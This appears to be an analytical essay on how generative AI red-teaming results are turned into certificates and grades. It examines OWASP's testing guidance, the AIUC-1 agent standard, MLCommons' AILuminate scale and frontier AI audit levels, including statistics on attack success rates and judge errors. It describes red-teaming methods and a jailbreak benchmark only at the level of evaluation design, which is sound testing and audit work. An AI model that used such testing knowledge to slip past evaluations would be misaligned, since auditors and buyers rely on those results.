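OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security flaws, released the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) on 20 October through its Gen AI Security Project. The manual sets out eight phases of red-teaming, from planning and reconnaissance to impact assessment, reporting and repair. It covers models, applications and agents, and emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

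OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* tells testers to run each test several times, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system. It says reports on agents should give the steps to reproduce a finding and the rate at which it recurred, because a single pass or fail does not suit a model that behaves probabilistically. It also tells testers to send attacks through the live system's filters rather than straight to the model, and to report any kind of threat they left untested as a finding.

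Under its rule, a test fails if the harm is unacceptably severe given how likely someone is to send the attack. Testers should assume that attackers already know the attack, so the likelihood is high whenever outsiders can write to the system directly. OWASP adds that testers should not dismiss serious outcomes just because they rarely observed them. A test could therefore fail because of a single leak of medical records in 500 runs, but might pass with rude answers in 50 of them.

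OWASP's criterion is a better guide to what matters than a percentage alone, but two auditors could apply it to the same log and disagree. OWASP doesn't specify a number of runs or a confidence level. The company also decides which harms are acceptable and can remove attacks with acceptable outcomes before the test begins, which can lower the measured rate. The auditor therefore needs a list of the removed attacks and the reason for each removal.

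A test can also count as a pass if the attack succeeds but sets off an alarm that staff would respond to quickly enough. In that case, an auditor should ask for both the share of attacks that succeeded and the share that succeeded unnoticed. The second figure depends on people and procedures as well as the model.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents in 2025. The standard combines management rules with tests and produces a verdict. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing, counts 51 requirements with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, in areas such as security, reliability and data privacy. These numbers may change because the standard is updated every quarter.

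AIUC runs the technical tests, and an accredited auditor examines the company seeking certification. BSI, for example, audits operational controls, including governance, policies and processes. Sensiba, another auditor, writes that the auditor must review live code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. The audit is annual, and the technical tests take place at least once a quarter.

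Quarterly tests are an advantage over a 42001 certificate, because a model can change within days. "Thousands of prompts" is also a large test compared with most published red-teaming. If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.1 percent, but the bound can be much higher if the attacks are variations on a few templates. A buyer who knows only the number of prompts cannot tell whether the attacks were independent.

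The rule for deciding whether results count as a pass matters just as much. *AIUC-1*, a Zeno.FM podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of the audit firm Schellman, starts from the fact that agents are not deterministic. But its summary describes the outcome as all or nothing, with a company either passing thousands of adversarial scans or not.

Taken literally, that rule would be very harsh. An agent that fails on 1 in 5,000 attacks has a 55 percent chance of getting through 3,000 attacks without a failure, and only a 9 percent chance of doing so in four quarterly tests in a row. Most agents would soon lose their certificates, unless the scheme tolerated some failures or let companies repair them.

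The AIUC-1 certification process includes repairs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC helps a company close gaps and then runs the tests. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, an account by the vendor Fin, the testing stage ends once the company has identified and mitigated its vulnerabilities, and the audit report includes the results. Repairs make products safer, but the certificate then describes the repaired system, so its value as evidence depends on how the tester checked the repairs. A retest with the same prompts shows little about how the system handles new ones, and a company that can repeat a test until it passes is more likely to pass by luck. The audit report should therefore give the first result, every retest, and the number of runs in each.

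ISO/IEC 42006 would rule out AIUC's several roles because it forbids a certifier to advise the companies it certifies. The outside auditor reduces this conflict for the operational controls but not for the attacks, which AIUC runs itself. AIUC's response is to tie the scheme to insurance through Lloyd's of London, so that the tester has, in the podcast's phrase, "skin in the game". An insurer that passes weak agents will pay more claims, which gives it a better incentive than a certifier's fee alone would. But this works only for harms that lead to a claim, and an agent that gives thousands of people slightly bad advice may never lead to one.

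The useful document for a buyer is the audit report, not the badge. The buyer should check it for the number of attacks and repeats, the judge's error rates, the tolerable rate, and whether the pass is based on the measured rate or an upper bound.

### AILuminate's five grades

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, takes a different approach with AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chat models that it released in December 2024. MLCommons runs the official test itself, with about 12,000 hidden prompts across 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. An automated evaluator built from several models decides whether each response breaks the rules. The share of violating responses then determines the grade:

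| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half as many as the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many as the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 and up to 3 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

MLCommons built the reference baseline from small open-weight models. Four of the five grades are relative to this baseline, and "good" means about as safe as the baseline. A customer therefore cannot determine from the grade whether an assistant leaks data in fewer than 2 percent of attacks.

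The scale grades systems on the measured share of violations, with no margin for sampling error. With 12,000 prompts, this matters little in the middle of the scale, but it does matter at the top, where "excellent" allows at most 11 violations. If the prompts are independent, a system with a true violation rate of exactly 0.1 percent gets the top grade 46 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.15 percent gets it about 5 percent of the time. A rule that required the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound to be below 0.1 percent would allow at most 6 violations.

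The evaluator's errors are a bigger threat to the top grade. If it wrongly flagged just 1 in 1,000 safe responses, a flawless system would average 12 violations and miss "excellent" more than half the time. FAR.AI's judge, described earlier, had a false positive rate of 2.3 percent, although on harder material. For systems near the top grade, people have to check the flagged responses, which is feasible with only about a dozen per system.

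Most of the prompts are also plain requests, not jailbreaks, so the grade is closer to a measure of ordinary misuse than to a red-team result. In October 2025, MLCommons published a first jailbreak benchmark, which compares a system's safety score with and without attacks. The difference between the two scores shows more about resistance to attack than either score alone, provided the evaluator judges both sets of responses equally well.

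### Levels of assurance for frontier developers

Product certificates do not settle how outsiders should check the companies that build the most capable models. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which independent auditors would use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They define four AI Assurance Levels, from an audit of a system over a limited period at level 1 to continuous verification at level 4 that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

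Unlike accountants' limited and reasonable assurance, an AI Assurance Level also depends on what the auditor can see and how much the auditor has to take on trust. It is not a statistical confidence level. If 50 attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is the same whether or not the auditor had full access. But full access gives more confidence that the 50 attacks took place, that no others were left out, and that the company sells the model the auditor tested.

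The proposal's main strength is that it covers the company's security, internal use of models and decisions as well as single tests. Its main difficulty, which certifiers also face, is that an auditor needs a standard precise enough that a claim can fail it.

### Whether certification is premature

Those who think certification has come too early can cite the standards bodies. NIST considers consistent practices to be just emerging, the proposal for part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 describes methods as fragmented, and the international network has left both red-teaming and the interpretation of results for later. Depending on which judge scores them, the same responses can produce a success rate of 3 or 53 percent. A certificate based on such a test may give buyers more confidence than the test justifies. It can also entrench a weak method, because companies that have paid for a certificate have little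 reason to want a harder test.

Supporters answer that companies are buying agents now. The Cloud Security Alliance has added AIUC-1 to its public registry of assessed companies because, it says, organisations need a clear way to identify suppliers whose controls a third party has checked. Without a certificate, most buyers would rely on a questionnaire that the supplier fills in. Even a crude outside test will find some faults that a questionnaire misses, and AIUC-1's quarterly updates allow the method to improve as it is used. Test methods may also stabilise faster if someone has to apply them to real products every week.

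The supporters have the better case when a certificate attests that a company has certain procedures, or that a named tester ran a defined test and got a certain result, because the certifier can check these things today. The critics are more convincing about certificates that call an agent "safe" or "secure" without stating the pass mark. Such certificates could be improved before the science of red-teaming is settled. For example, a certificate for the shop's assistant could state that a named laboratory sent 3,000 single-message attacks, drawn at random from a published list of types, to a dated version with its safeguards on. It could add that people confirmed 4 leaks, that the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.3 percent if the attacks are independent, and that the limit set before the test was 0.5 percent. A buyer worried about long conversations could then see that the certificate does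 not cover them.
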